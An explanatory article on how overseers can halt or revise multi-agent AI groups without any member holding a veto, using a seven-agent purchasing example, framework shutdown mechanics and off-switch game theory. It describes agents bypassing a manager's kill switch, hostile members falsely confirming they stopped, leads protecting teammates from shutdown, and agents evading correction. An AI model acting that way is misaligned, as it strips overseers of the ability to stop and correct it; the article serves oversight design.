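# Halting or revising the collective objective of multi-agent AI systems without giving any member a veto

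## What it means to halt or revise a group's objective, and what a veto is

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide a task among themselves. Each agent is typically a large language model that can use tools to search, send messages, write to files and spend money, and that passes plans and results to the other agents. The people responsible for such a group need to be able to stop it and to change its objective. If their order has to pass through an agent that has crashed, misread the order or been taken over by an attacker, that one agent can keep the whole group going. Conversely, if any agent can stop or redirect the group by itself, an error in one agent is enough to do so.

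### Seven purchasing agents

Some businesses already buy things this way. Ramp (2026), a vendor of finance software, announced a set of agents that sort employees' requests, look for suppliers, review contract terms and check compliance. A vendor's announcement is poor evidence of how well such groups work. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) describes agents that negotiate supplier contracts and close deals. Fortune (2026) describes businesses set up by Andon Labs in which a lead agent directs other agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics.

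Suppose a firm hands its purchasing to seven agents. One, the coordinator, splits up the work and assigns it. The other six take requests from staff, search for suppliers, negotiate, check compliance, place orders and make payments. Each agent is a *member* of the group. The *overseer* is the person or body outside the group that is entitled to correct it, here the firm's head of purchasing. Up to two members may be *faulty*, meaning that they are silent, mistaken, compromised or opposed. Nobody knows in advance which members are faulty, and the coordinator may be one of them. Members can also start *subagents* to do part of their work. For example, the agent that searches for suppliers might start five to compare quotes.

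At first the group buys whatever staff request at the lowest price. Then the overseer decides that the group should buy only from suppliers with a current security certificate, even if they charge more.

### Where the objective resides

The *collective objective* is what the group as a whole is working towards. It may be written in one document or spread across the members' instructions, rewards and memories. The term does not imply that the group has a mind of its own. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) treated emergent goals in groups of advanced agents as speculative and reported no known example of collective agency among language-model agents as of February 2025. The definition does not require collective agency, since an assembly line works towards finished cars without being an agent.

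The obvious place to find a group's objective is its coordinator's instructions. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of a small shop that AI agents ran in the company's offices, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and the shopkeeping agent, Claudius, had to report back to the CEO. In the purchasing group, the overseer would add a sentence about certificates to the coordinator's instructions. This changes the work of other agents only if the sentence reaches them. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists settings that fail to reach another component and failed handoffs as separate types of fault. In one user's report about the PraisonAI framework, the receiving agent got no task because the user's message entered the chat history too late for that agent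 to see it.

Members also work from a shared plan. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that shared memory of goals keeps a group working toward one final objective. The same memory can keep the group working toward an old objective, and *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026) describes how. After a requirement changes from its third version to its fourth, an agent retrieves the newest requirement and the newest stored plan, then follows the plan to ship the order. Both items are the latest versions, but the plan is based on the third version of the requirement. Similarly, an ordering agent that has correctly read the rule on certificates could still send next month's order to an uncertified supplier because the order was already in the schedule.

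Rewards are harder to see. If the negotiator's developers trained it on the discounts it won, its tendency to seek discounts is in the model's weights, which a sentence in the coordinator's prompt does not change. Even without such training, a member can come to put its own subgoal ahead of the overall goal from which it was derived. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this goal drift. A common example is a verifier that gives so much weight to admitting only answers beyond doubt that it rejects results which already satisfy the task.

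Finally, some habits arise between members. In the office shop, Anthropic staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and the CEO agent had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence". More aggressive prompting eventually curbed this. Researchers have studied how conventions form among agents using the naming game, described in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025). The experimenters pair agents at random, and each agent picks a word from a fixed pool. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ. No rule rewards agreement across the whole population, yet populations settle on one word. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this held in experiments by Ashery and colleagues with groups of up to 200 agents. The experiments also showed that a group can lean towards particular words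 even when its agents show no preference when tested alone.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the convention may not form in the interaction at all, because the models may only be reproducing their training text. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model following a fixed script would stick to its predetermined word, whereas in the experiments a committed minority of agents could overturn the word a population had settled on. In either case, an overseer has no line of text to edit. Clearing the agents' accumulated memories should remove the convention if it is stored there, but it will probably return if it comes from training.

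Suppose the overseer changes only the coordinator's instructions. The schedule in the shared plan still lists the old supplier. The negotiator still favours the biggest discount, and the ordering agent still turns first to whichever supplier the group used last time, a habit that isn't in any agent's instructions. The seven agents are now serving two objectives. If the overseer instead edits only the plan, the coordinator will write the old schedule back the next time it plans.

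### Halting, pausing and revising

To *halt* the group is to stop everything it does towards its objective. A *pause* is a halt that the overseer intends to lift, so the work has to stay in a state the members can resume from. To *revise* is to replace the collective objective with another while the group continues to exist. Switching off seven agents and installing seven new ones with new instructions is therefore a halt followed by the creation of a new group, rather than a revision.

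A group has halted only when every member has stopped, and stopping only some members can be worse than stopping none. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, point out that a few agents may stay active after a global shutdown command, and that their actions may be unsafe without the rest of the system around them. They compare this to a pilot taking off while air traffic controllers around the world are on strike. If the compliance checker stops and the ordering agent does not, the firm keeps spending money without compliance checks. Critch and Krueger also warn that individually safe shutdowns may be unsafe together, as when all the doctors in a hospital take a sick day at once. And they ask what it means to shut down a system that can first send a copy of its source code to another system. The purchasing group has a milder version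 of this problem, since it has not halted if the supplier searcher stops while its five subagents keep asking for quotes.

Halting can also require further action. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, imagine an agent that has begun to construct a building when it receives the shutdown signal. If it stops controlling its heavy machinery at once, it might endanger people nearby, but if it takes down what it has built, parts of it could keep running for days. A purchasing group faces a similar problem when it has half-signed contracts or paid deposits. The overseer has to decide beforehand which closing actions, such as cancelling an unconfirmed order, are part of the halt. Otherwise a member that is slow to stop can always claim that its next purchase is one of them.

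Halts and revisions also fail differently. When a halt fails, some or all of the group carries on as before, whereas a failed revision may leave some members working towards the new objective and others towards the old one, and they may undo each other's work.

### Corrigible agents

An agent is *corrigible* if it accepts correction or shutdown by its overseer and does not work against it. Soares and colleagues give a fuller definition in four parts:

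1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system, even as the system modifies itself or creates new subsystems. It may therefore create new agents only if those agents are corrigible too.

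Some later definitions are narrower. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, considers only agents that shut down on request and do not try to prevent the request. A definition for groups has to keep the requirement on new agents, since any member may start subagents during ordinary work.

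An agent that pursues a goal will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation with that goal intact, so it has a reason to avoid being shut down or given a different goal. Thorstad objects that this argument predicts little without further assumptions, because an agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting people's preferences, may conflict with self-preservation.

A corrigible agent does not necessarily build corrigible subagents. Soares and colleagues examined an agent that maximises a utility function, a numerical score of outcomes, with a correction term that makes it expect the same score whether or not someone presses its shutdown button. This agent shuts down when it observes the press, but it will not give up any of its expected score to make sure that the agents it builds also shut down. In their example, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery.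 It prefers software that ignores the shutdown command if that software is better for its ordinary goal by any amount ε, no matter how large the loss δ in the event of a shutdown, because the correction term makes up for that loss. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also treats "corrigible progeny" as a separate requirement, and introduces it only for agents that act over more than one step.

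*Group corrigibility* is the corrigibility of the group as a whole, taking into account how members respond to one another. It needs a separate name because agents that are individually corrigible can be collectively incorrigible, as *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) shows.

### Blocking vetoes and forcing vetoes

A *veto* over a halt or revision is one member's power to decide the outcome alone, by either blocking the change or forcing it. The everyday meaning covers only blocking. Both powers have exact definitions in a branch of game theory.

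A simple game consists of a set of players N and a function v. A coalition S is any subset of the players, and v(S) = 1 if S can decide, that is, change the status quo, and v(S) = 0 if it cannot. A coalition that can decide still can after more players join. In *The topology of simple games*, Valentiner and Volić (2025) call a player a "vetoer" if it belongs to every coalition that can decide, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council does when the Council adopts a resolution. A vetoer has a *blocking veto*. They call a player a "passer" if every coalition that contains it can decide. A passer has a *forcing veto*. A player with both is a dictator.

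Since larger coalitions never lose the ability to decide, it is enough to look at one coalition for each kind of veto. Member i has

- a blocking veto if v(N∖{i}) = 0, that is, if all the others together cannot decide;
- a forcing veto if v({i}) = 1, that is, if it can decide alone.

*Complexity of comparison of influence of players in simple games* (2008) identifies a dictator by exactly this pair of conditions.

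A coalition can "decide" a change if it can bring the change about by any route the system allows, with or without a vote. Suppose the overseer's stop order reaches the other six purchasing agents only through the coordinator. Then no coalition without the coordinator can carry out the halt, so the coordinator has a blocking veto even though nobody gave it a vote. If the other six stop whenever the coordinator sends them the order, it also has a forcing veto.

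The office shop came close to a forced change of leadership. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had backed one suggestion. Claudius was only one member, but its acceptance of this false claim was enough to lead it to announce that a human colleague had been elected the actual CEO, and the people running the experiment had to take back control.

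### Why the default matters

Whether a member can block a halt or force one depends on the default, which is what happens when the members do not agree. This is true, for example, of a unanimity rule among the seven purchasing agents.

If the group continues unless all seven members agree to stop, only the full group can halt it, so v(N) = 1 and every smaller coalition has value 0. No six members can stop the group without the seventh, so each member has a blocking veto. If a payments agent crashes overnight and answers no messages, the group keeps buying because that agent cannot agree to stop.

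If the group stops unless all seven members agree to continue, a single refusal halts it. Then v({i}) = 1 for every member, so each has a forcing veto. The crashed payments agent now stops the firm's purchasing, because its silence doesn't count as agreement.

The exchange is general. Keep the voting rule v but require it for continuing instead of for halting. The members S who want a halt now get it whenever the remaining members, N∖S, are too few to carry the vote to continue. This gives a new game, the dual of the old one:

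v*(S) = 1 exactly when v(N∖S) = 0.

When S is a single member i, the condition for a forcing veto under the new default is the same as the condition for a blocking veto under the old one. Likewise, the condition for a blocking veto under the new default is the same as the condition for a forcing veto under the old one. Valentiner and Volić give the US jury as an everyday example, since its unanimity requirement produces either kind of game, depending on whether guilt or innocence counts as the change.

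Under unanimity, reversing the default therefore changes which error a faulty member can cause but still leaves each member with a veto. For the purchasing firm, an unwanted halt means late deliveries, while a blocked halt lets money go to the wrong suppliers for as long as the fault lasts, so an overseer might well prefer the late deliveries. But with up to two faulty members, a group that any member can stop may hardly ever run. Giving up unanimity removes both vetoes. If any four of the seven members can halt the group, no member can block or force a halt alone, though the right number depends on how many members may be faulty.

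A default in favour of change is much more dangerous for revisions than for halts, because a halt always has the same result, whereas a revision can install any objective that someone proposes. If a proposed objective takes effect unless all seven members agree to keep the present one, a single compromised member can make the whole group buy from an attacker's company.

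## How to find the vetoes a design already contains

Designers usually give a member a veto by accident, through ordinary decisions about which agent passes on messages, holds a password or declares the work finished. An auditor can find these vetoes by tracing a halt order from the overseer to everything the group can do, then tracing a revision the same way.

### Tracing the order to each effect

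The auditor first lists the ways the group acts on the world. The purchasing agents email suppliers, accept contracts, place orders, make payments and start subagents. For each effect, the auditor writes down every route by which the overseer's order could stop it. A route is the set of members that have to do something for the order to work. Suppose the overseer tells the coordinator to stop payments, and the coordinator passes the order to the payments agent, which stops paying. That route is {coordinator, payments agent}. If the finance department can ring the bank and freeze the account, the route is the empty set, because no member has to do anything.

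A member has a blocking veto over the halt if it belongs to every route for stopping at least one effect. This is the earlier condition v(N∖{i}) = 0, applied to wiring instead of votes. If the overseer can stop an effect by an empty route, which contains no members, that effect gives no member a blocking veto.

For each member on a route, the auditor asks whether the halt still works if that member is

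- silent, and never answers;
- slow, and answers after the payment has gone out;
- dissenting, and openly refuses;
- hostile, and does whatever would defeat the halt, such as reporting that it has stopped while it carries on.

A design that withstands a hostile member also withstands a silent, slow or dissenting one, because a hostile member can stay silent, delay or refuse. Asking about each case is still useful because the repairs differ. A time limit deals with silence and slowness, and removing the right to refuse deals with dissent. Neither helps against a member that promptly and falsely confirms that it has stopped. The overseer then needs a way to act without going through the member, and has to check the effect directly, for example by reading the bank statement.

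To find forcing vetoes, the auditor asks what a single member could send, write or switch off that would make the whole group stop.

For a revision, the auditor lists where the objective is stored, such as the coordinator's instructions, the shared plan and each member's memory, and asks, for each place, who can write the new objective there, who has to read it and who can write the old one back. A member that can single-handedly change what the others work towards has a forcing veto over revisions. Commit protocols address the separate problem of making all the members switch at the same moment.

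### Orders that pass through one agent

Many multi-agent frameworks put a coordinator between the members. Microsoft's *Group Chat Orchestration* describes group chats in its Agent Framework in which an orchestrator decides who speaks next. The orchestrator may be a fixed rotation, custom code or a model that follows a prompt. A model can fail in all four ways, whereas a fixed rotation can crash but cannot dissent. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes a looser pattern called Magentic, in which the developer supplies a goal, a manager and some specialists, and the manager decides how the team works. Unless the developer adds another route, a new goal reaches the specialists only through the manager.

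Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature called agent teams, off by default, in which one session, the lead, starts other sessions, called teammates. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the operator normally controls the team by telling the lead in plain language what to do. The lead keeps that role for its whole session, and no teammate can take over. It has to message each teammate separately, so if it sends shutdown requests to only five of six teammates, the sixth keeps running.

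This arrangement makes one agent, the lead, responsible for stopping others. The lead might misjudge the order, delay it until the work is finished, or protect a teammate against instructions, which researchers call peer preservation. However, the lead has no veto over an operator who knows that they can open any teammate's session and deal with it directly.

The auditor also has to include non-member software on the route. In Claude Code's auto mode, which spares the operator permission prompts, a classifier reviews every message between agents, including shutdown requests, and the messages it blocks never arrive. A shutdown request also fails if the program cannot write to the recipient's mailbox file, for example because the disk is full. The sending agent then receives an error, which it still has to act on.

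### Requests that the recipient may refuse

When the lead sends a Claude Code teammate a shutdown request, the teammate can approve it and exit or, in Anthropic's words, "reject with an explanation". The explanation may be useful, since the teammate might be halfway through changing a file.

The operator can then overrule the teammate. If the teammate runs inside the main terminal, the operator can stop it by selecting it in a list and pressing x, or interrupt only its current turn by opening its session and pressing Escape. If it runs in a separate pane, the operator can work in that pane directly. Those panes may depend on tmux, a program that keeps terminal sessions running, and a tmux session sometimes remains after the Claude Code session that created it ends. The operator then has to find the leftover session and end it with a tmux command.

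A teammate may still be running when it appears to have stopped. Once every agent in the list has been idle for 30 seconds, the idle teammates disappear from view but keep running. A teammate that approves a shutdown finishes its current request or tool call before shutting down. If the lead messages a main-terminal teammate that is no longer running, Claude Code restarts that teammate with its saved conversation. Teammates may therefore resume work if an operator stops them but leaves the lead running.

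On Unix systems, the signal SIGTERM requests that a process end. The process can save its files first, or it can ignore the signal. SIGKILL makes the operating system's kernel end the process, which cannot catch or ignore the signal. Software that manages other programs usually sends SIGTERM, waits, and then sends SIGKILL if the process is still running. By default, Docker waits ten seconds and Kubernetes thirty. The timer runs outside the process, so SIGKILL ends the process whether it is unresponsive, slow or ignoring SIGTERM.

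In Claude Code, the shutdown request corresponds to the polite signal and the x key to the forced one, but the operator has to decide how long to wait before pressing x. AutoGen, an older Microsoft framework, also has both. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes an external stop that ends a run gracefully and a cancellation token that kills the task at once and may leave the team in an inconsistent state. Agno, another framework, lets an outside program cancel a team's run by sending a request to the server (*Team Run Cancellation*).

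AutoGen's pause function was weaker than either of its two ways of stopping a team. In the version Microsoft documented in May 2025, it called a pause method on each agent, and by default that method did nothing. An operator's pause therefore had no effect on an agent unless the developer had written pausing behaviour for it.

A forced stop has limits too. Killing a Unix process does not kill the processes it has started, so an agent's subagents may carry on without it. A forced stop also does not cancel an order already sent to a supplier. If the payments agent is killed while it is sending a deposit, the overseer may not know whether the bank received the instruction. These limits are a good reason to ask an agent to shut down before forcing it to, provided the request has a deadline.

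Forced stops can also create a forcing veto. An ordinary Unix process may send SIGKILL to other processes that belong to the same user. If all seven purchasing agents run under one user account and can use the command line, any of them can kill the other six. A diagram of the agents' messages would not show this. Running each agent under its own account removes this power.

### Runs that end when an agent says so

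Some groups stop only when an agent announces that the work is finished. Microsoft's *Termination*, a guide to AutoGen, gives an example with a writer and a critic. The developer tells the critic to respond with "APPROVE" once the writer has dealt with its feedback, and the run ends when that word appears in a message. The developer probably means to leave the decision to the critic, but the condition as written does not check who wrote the word, so the writer can end the run by using it, even by accident.

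In another version of the example, only the critic has an approve function, and calling it ends the run. The critic therefore has both a blocking and a forcing veto over the ending. Developers can change this by combining approval with a ten-message condition, using "or" or "and", which differ by one character in the code. If the run stops after ten messages *or* on approval, the critic can end it early but cannot keep it going past ten messages. If the run stops only after ten messages *and* approval, the critic can keep it going indefinitely by withholding approval.

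AutoGen also offers a time limit and a stop that an outside program can trigger, for example with a Stop button. But in a group chat, it checks all these conditions only after an agent responds. Going by that description, an agent that hangs mid-turn blocks both the time limit and the Stop button, leaving only the cancellation token to stop the chat.

In a sample from Microsoft's newer Agent Framework, the manager's instructions include "Only finish after both have contributed meaningfully", so a participant that contributes nothing could keep the manager from finishing. The sample therefore also ends the chat once the agents have written four messages, but if they all go silent before then, the count never reaches four.

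*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents are poor judges of when to stop. The study uses 1,642 traces (full records of runs) from seven frameworks. Expert annotators first sorted the failures in about 150 traces into 14 types. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A language model then applied the same labels to the larger collection.

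Two of the 14 failure types concern stopping. In 12.4% of the failures, agents carried on too long because they did not recognise the conditions for ending their work. In 6.2%, they stopped too early. Some of the paper's charts give other percentages.

The agents in these runs were deciding whether a task was complete, so these figures do not measure how often agents disobey an order to halt. The runs also used models from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may well differ for current models. Cemri and colleagues tried remedies in which only a verifier, a CTO agent or "superior agents" could end the work. This stops the other agents from quitting early, but it also gives the chosen agent a blocking veto unless the run has a limit on rounds or time. That may be acceptable for finishing a task, since some agent has to judge whether the result is good enough. A halt should never depend on that judgement,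 so a design needs separate mechanisms for finishing and halting.

Newer work gives reasons for caution about the percentages but does not replace them. *MASIF* (2026) took 1,048 traces from the same collection, added 780 others and had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mark "implicit failures". Two people then checked 45 of the traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed. Only five of the 21 were spotted by both people, so human annotators overlook many failures as well. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. It gives a different list of failures for agents that each keep their own private context. One is "filing with a request outstanding", which it matches to premature termination. The purchasing agents would do this if they placed an order before the compliance checker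 had replied.

### Credentials, records and subagents

A member can also have a veto because of something that only it holds. In one system that Cemri and colleagues examined, which uses simulated everyday apps from the AppWorld benchmark, only the supervisor agent holds the credentials. If an agent like that crashes, no other member can log in to undo what the group has started, and if it turns hostile, it can carry on alone after the others have stopped. The overseer can hold a second set of credentials that can revoke the first, or issue leases, which are permissions that expire unless someone renews them.

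Records cause the same trouble when only one member can read them. In Claude Code, new teammates do not receive the lead's conversation history, so if the operator explained the new objective only to the lead, they learn of it only from what the lead writes to them. Shared records can also bring back an old objective. Claude Code keeps the shared task list on disk after the session ends so that a resumed session can continue with it. After a revision, the operator has to clear out the old tasks, or teammates may pick them up again.

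Subagents are hard to stop if only the member that started them knows they exist. Claude Code limits this problem. Teammates cannot start their own teammates, teammates running in the main terminal cannot leave subagents running in the background, and a configuration file lists the team's members. But when the team feature is on, any subagent that Claude names starts as a teammate without a confirmation prompt, so a team can form without the operator asking for one. The auditor should therefore take the list of members from the running system, not from the design document.

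### The audit of the seven purchasing agents

Suppose the head of purchasing gives every order to the coordinator, which passes it to the other six members as a request they may refuse. All seven can then block a halt, the coordinator by not passing the order on and each of the others by refusing it. The firm's first repair lets the overseer send a forced stop directly to each member's process. The table shows the vetoes that remain after that repair, assuming the firm has no replacement agents ready.

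| Member | What only this member does | Veto over a halt | Veto over the new rule on certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | Passes on orders and writes the shared plan | Forces, if the others comply with its requests | Blocks by keeping the old plan; forces by writing its own |
| Intake agent | Takes requests from staff | None | None: the ordering agent can turn requests down |
| Supplier searcher | Knows its five subagents | Blocks: they keep asking for quotes | None: it cannot place an order |
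| Negotiator | Accepts contract terms for the firm | None | Blocks: it can still commit the firm to an uncertified supplier |
| Compliance checker | Holds the list of certificates | None | Blocks: the others cannot tell which suppliers qualify |
| Ordering agent | Keeps the record of open orders | Blocks: nobody else can find the orders to cancel | Blocks: it can keep ordering from the old schedule |
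| Payments agent | Holds the bank login | Blocks: nobody else can cancel scheduled payments | Blocks: it can keep paying uncertified suppliers |

The firm can remove the three remaining blocking vetoes over a halt by keeping its own list of subagents, its own record of orders and a second bank login. For the revision, it needs its own copy of the certificate list, control over who may write to the shared plan, and replacement agents it can start with the new instructions when a member will not follow them.

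Up to two members may be faulty at once, so the auditor repeats the check for each of the 21 possible pairs, asking whether every route contains at least one member of the pair. Suppose the only copies of the firm's record of orders were held by the ordering agent and the compliance checker. Neither could withhold the record alone, but together they could. Giving a copy to a third member would help if the other two fell silent, but it would not be enough if they were hostile, because they could produce two matching false records against the one true one. It would be better for the firm to keep the record in a system that no member can alter.

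## Why a group of correctable agents may not be correctable

Even if an overseer can reach every member directly, the members may act before the overseer answers. Choosing members that each accept correction is not enough to prevent this. Agrawal and colleagues describe two agents, neither of them faulty, that would each wait for a human's approval if they ran alone but go ahead without it when they run together. Their example extends an older model with one agent and one off switch.

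### One agent and one off switch

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues study an agent that wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly how good its planned action would be. The agent has three options:

- *act*: carry out the action at once, bypassing the human, for instance by disabling the off switch;
- *wait*: propose the action and let the human approve it or switch the agent off;
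- *switch off*: shut itself down, which is worth 0.

The human knows the action's true value, so the agent can learn from the human's answer. If the human never made mistakes, waiting for that answer could not turn out worse than the other two options, because good actions would go ahead and bad ones would not. Waiting helps only if the answer depends on the action's value, so an agent gains nothing by asking a human who presses the switch at random.

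Suppose a purchasing agent thinks an order has an 80% chance of saving the firm £1,000 and a 20% chance of losing it £3,000. Placing the order at once is worth £200 on average. If the head of purchasing knows which case applies and answers correctly nine times in ten, asking first is worth £660 on average. Asking is the better choice as long as the head of purchasing answers wrongly less than about 43% of the time.

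Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, worked out the comparison for any belief the agent might hold. Rearranged, their result is that asking beats acting when

P(bad) × P(human stops it, if bad) × average loss > P(good) × P(human stops it, if good) × average gain.

The left side is the loss that asking avoids, £540 in the example. The right side is what mistaken refusals cost, £80.

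Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a fallible human who approves an action of value u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)). Higher values of β make mistakes more likely. At β = 0 the human is always right, and as β grows the probability of approval approaches 50% whatever the action's value. For a given β, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. At β = 1, for example, the human approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time.

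Now let the agent's belief about u follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The 2016 paper gave a condition for waiting in which μ, σ and β appear on both sides. Agrawal and colleagues found a much simpler one. The agent waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

The agent waits when μ lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). It acts when μ is above that range and switches itself off when μ is below it. More uncertainty (a larger σ) widens the range, and a more error-prone human (a larger β) narrows it. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the range is −0.5 to 0.5.

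If μ is positive, the alternative to waiting is acting. The advantage of waiting is then the average of −u/(e^(u/β) + 1), since a refusal loses u when u is positive and saves |u| when u is negative. This equals e^(−u/(2β)) times −u/(e^(u/(2β)) + e^(−u/(2β))). Multiplying a normal density by e^(−u/(2β)) gives, up to a constant, another normal density whose mean is lower by σ²/(2β). The remaining factor is an odd function, so its average under the new density is zero exactly when the new mean is zero, that is, when μ = σ²/(2β). Waiting is better when μ is below this value. The same argument applies to negative μ, with switching off in place of acting.

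An agent is sometimes right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because it is nearly certain what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. A designer can encourage deference by making an agent uncertain about everything, but this makes the agent less useful. In the researchers' simulations, the agent produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced that value more when the agent had more actions to choose from.

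Even with one agent, the result requires the agent to have roughly correct beliefs and the human to know enough. Ryan Carey showed, in a reply summarised in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's post *New paper*, that an agent that has learned the wrong beliefs about human values may evade correction. Garber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an agent with private information sometimes avoids shutdown in optimal play, even when the human is perfectly rational.

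### Several agents and one human

In Agrawal and colleagues' multi-agent game, each agent has its own action and the same three options. The agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate. One human then decides about the agents that waited. The human and all the agents receive the same true payoff, but the agents may disagree about what it will be.

The best choice for one agent now depends on what the others choose. A *pure Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices, one per agent and none made at random, such that no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. If the agents reason correctly about each other and none of them randomizes, their choices form such an equilibrium.

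An agent is individually corrigible in this game if it would wait when all the others have switched off. The group is corrigible if two conditions hold:

1. Everyone waiting is a pure Nash equilibrium.
2. In every pure Nash equilibrium, each agent finds waiting at least as good as acting or switching off.

An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues shows why the second condition is needed, using an example of two nations whose AI systems respond to cyber threats. If both systems wait for human guidance, each nation gets a payoff of 6. If both act, each gets 3. If only one acts, its nation gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system that expects the other to wait should therefore wait, since 6 is more than 4, and a system that expects the other to act should act, since 3 is more than 2. This makes both waiting and both acting equilibria. An overseer could not rely on the systems to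 wait for guidance, because mutual suspicion is enough to make both act, which is worse for both nations. The payoffs were chosen by hand to illustrate the point.

### Two advertising campaigns

In a harder case from the published paper, it is not an equilibrium for both agents to wait. A firm is considering two advertising campaigns, and a different agent controls the launch of each. An agent can bypass the marketing manager's kill switch and launch its campaign, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, campaign 1 gets 40% of the budget and campaign 2 gets 60%, so the joint profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the profits each campaign would make on its own.

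Each agent expects its own campaign to make a profit (mean 0.48) and the other campaign to make a loss (mean −0.48), with a standard deviation of 1 for both beliefs. The manager knows the true profits but makes mistakes, choosing an option worth v with probability proportional to e^(v/β), where β = 1.

The table gives expected payoffs, with agent 1's estimate first and agent 2's second. The estimates differ only because the beliefs do.

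| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 acts** | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| **Agent 1 waits** | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| **Agent 1 switches off** | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If one agent has switched off, the other gets 0.49 by waiting and 0.48 by acting, so it waits. Both agents are individually corrigible, as the formula predicts, because 0.48 is below the limit of 0.5.

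Suppose instead that both plan to wait. Agent 1 expects 0.39 from this but 0.41 from acting, so it acts. Agent 2 then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Agent 1 has no reason to switch back, since waiting would now give it −0.18 instead of −0.10. Both agents acting is the only pure Nash equilibrium in the table.

By its own estimate, each agent would have been better off if both had waited. Agent 1 expects 0.39 if both wait and −0.10 in the equilibrium, while agent 2 expects 0.40 and 0.10. They launch anyway because waiting lets the manager run only the other agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching its own campaign removes that option.

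In the purchasing group, the negotiator might want a contract with one supplier and the ordering agent a bulk order from another, with both paid for from the same budget. If only one purchase were being considered, the agent that wanted it would ask the head of purchasing before committing the money. When both are being considered, each agent might commit the money first, without asking, to keep it from going to the purchase it thinks is worse.

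A general rule confirms the result without the table. Suppose agent 2 acts. Agent 1's *marginal contribution* z is the difference its own action then makes, here

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4u₁ − 0.4u₂.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that, given that agent 2 acts, agent 1 will wait if and only if it would wait in the one-agent game for an action worth z. If the two profits are independent, agent 1's belief about z has mean 0.4 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.384 and variance 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. Agent 1 acts because the mean is well above the limit, which is half the variance, or 0.32/2 = 0.16. Agent 2 also acts, since its mean is 0.576 and its limit is 0.36.

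The two agents in the example are barely corrigible, since 0.48 is close to the limit of 0.5, but smaller values also work. If the means are m and −m, agent 1 acts in response to acting when 0.8m is above 0.16, and agent 2 does so when 1.2m is above 0.36. Both acting is thus an equilibrium whenever m is greater than 0.3, while each agent alone would wait for any m up to 0.5.

### Payoffs that add up

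Corrigibility does carry over from the agents to the group if the joint payoff is simply u₁ + u₂. When both agents wait, the human has four options, worth 0, u₁, u₂ and u₁ + u₂. The weights the human gives them are 1, e^(u₁/β), e^(u₂/β) and e^((u₁+u₂)/β), and these sum to

(1 + e^(u₁/β)) × (1 + e^(u₂/β)).

Because the sum factors in this way, the human approves each action with the same probability as if the other did not exist. The expected payoff splits into a part for each action, and agent 1's choice affects only its own part. Agent 2's part is the same whether agent 1 acts, waits or switches off, so it cancels when agent 1 compares its options. Agent 1 therefore waits in the group exactly when it would wait alone.

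The argument works for any number of agents and any beliefs with well-defined averages. With additive payoffs, the group is corrigible if and only if every agent is individually corrigible. If each agent strictly prefers waiting when alone, the only pure Nash equilibrium is also for every agent to wait.

A small departure from additivity is enough to break this. Suppose the joint payoff is u₁ + u₂ + 0.15 if both agents act. In the purchasing group, the extra 0.15 might be the delivery charge saved when two orders come from one supplier. If agent 2 acts, agent 1's marginal contribution is u₁ + 0.15. With μ = 0.4, σ = 1 and β = 1, agent 1 is within its limit of 0.5 when alone, but when agent 2 acts, the mean of its marginal contribution rises to 0.55, which is over the limit, so it acts. If agent 2 has the same beliefs about its own order, both acting is an equilibrium.

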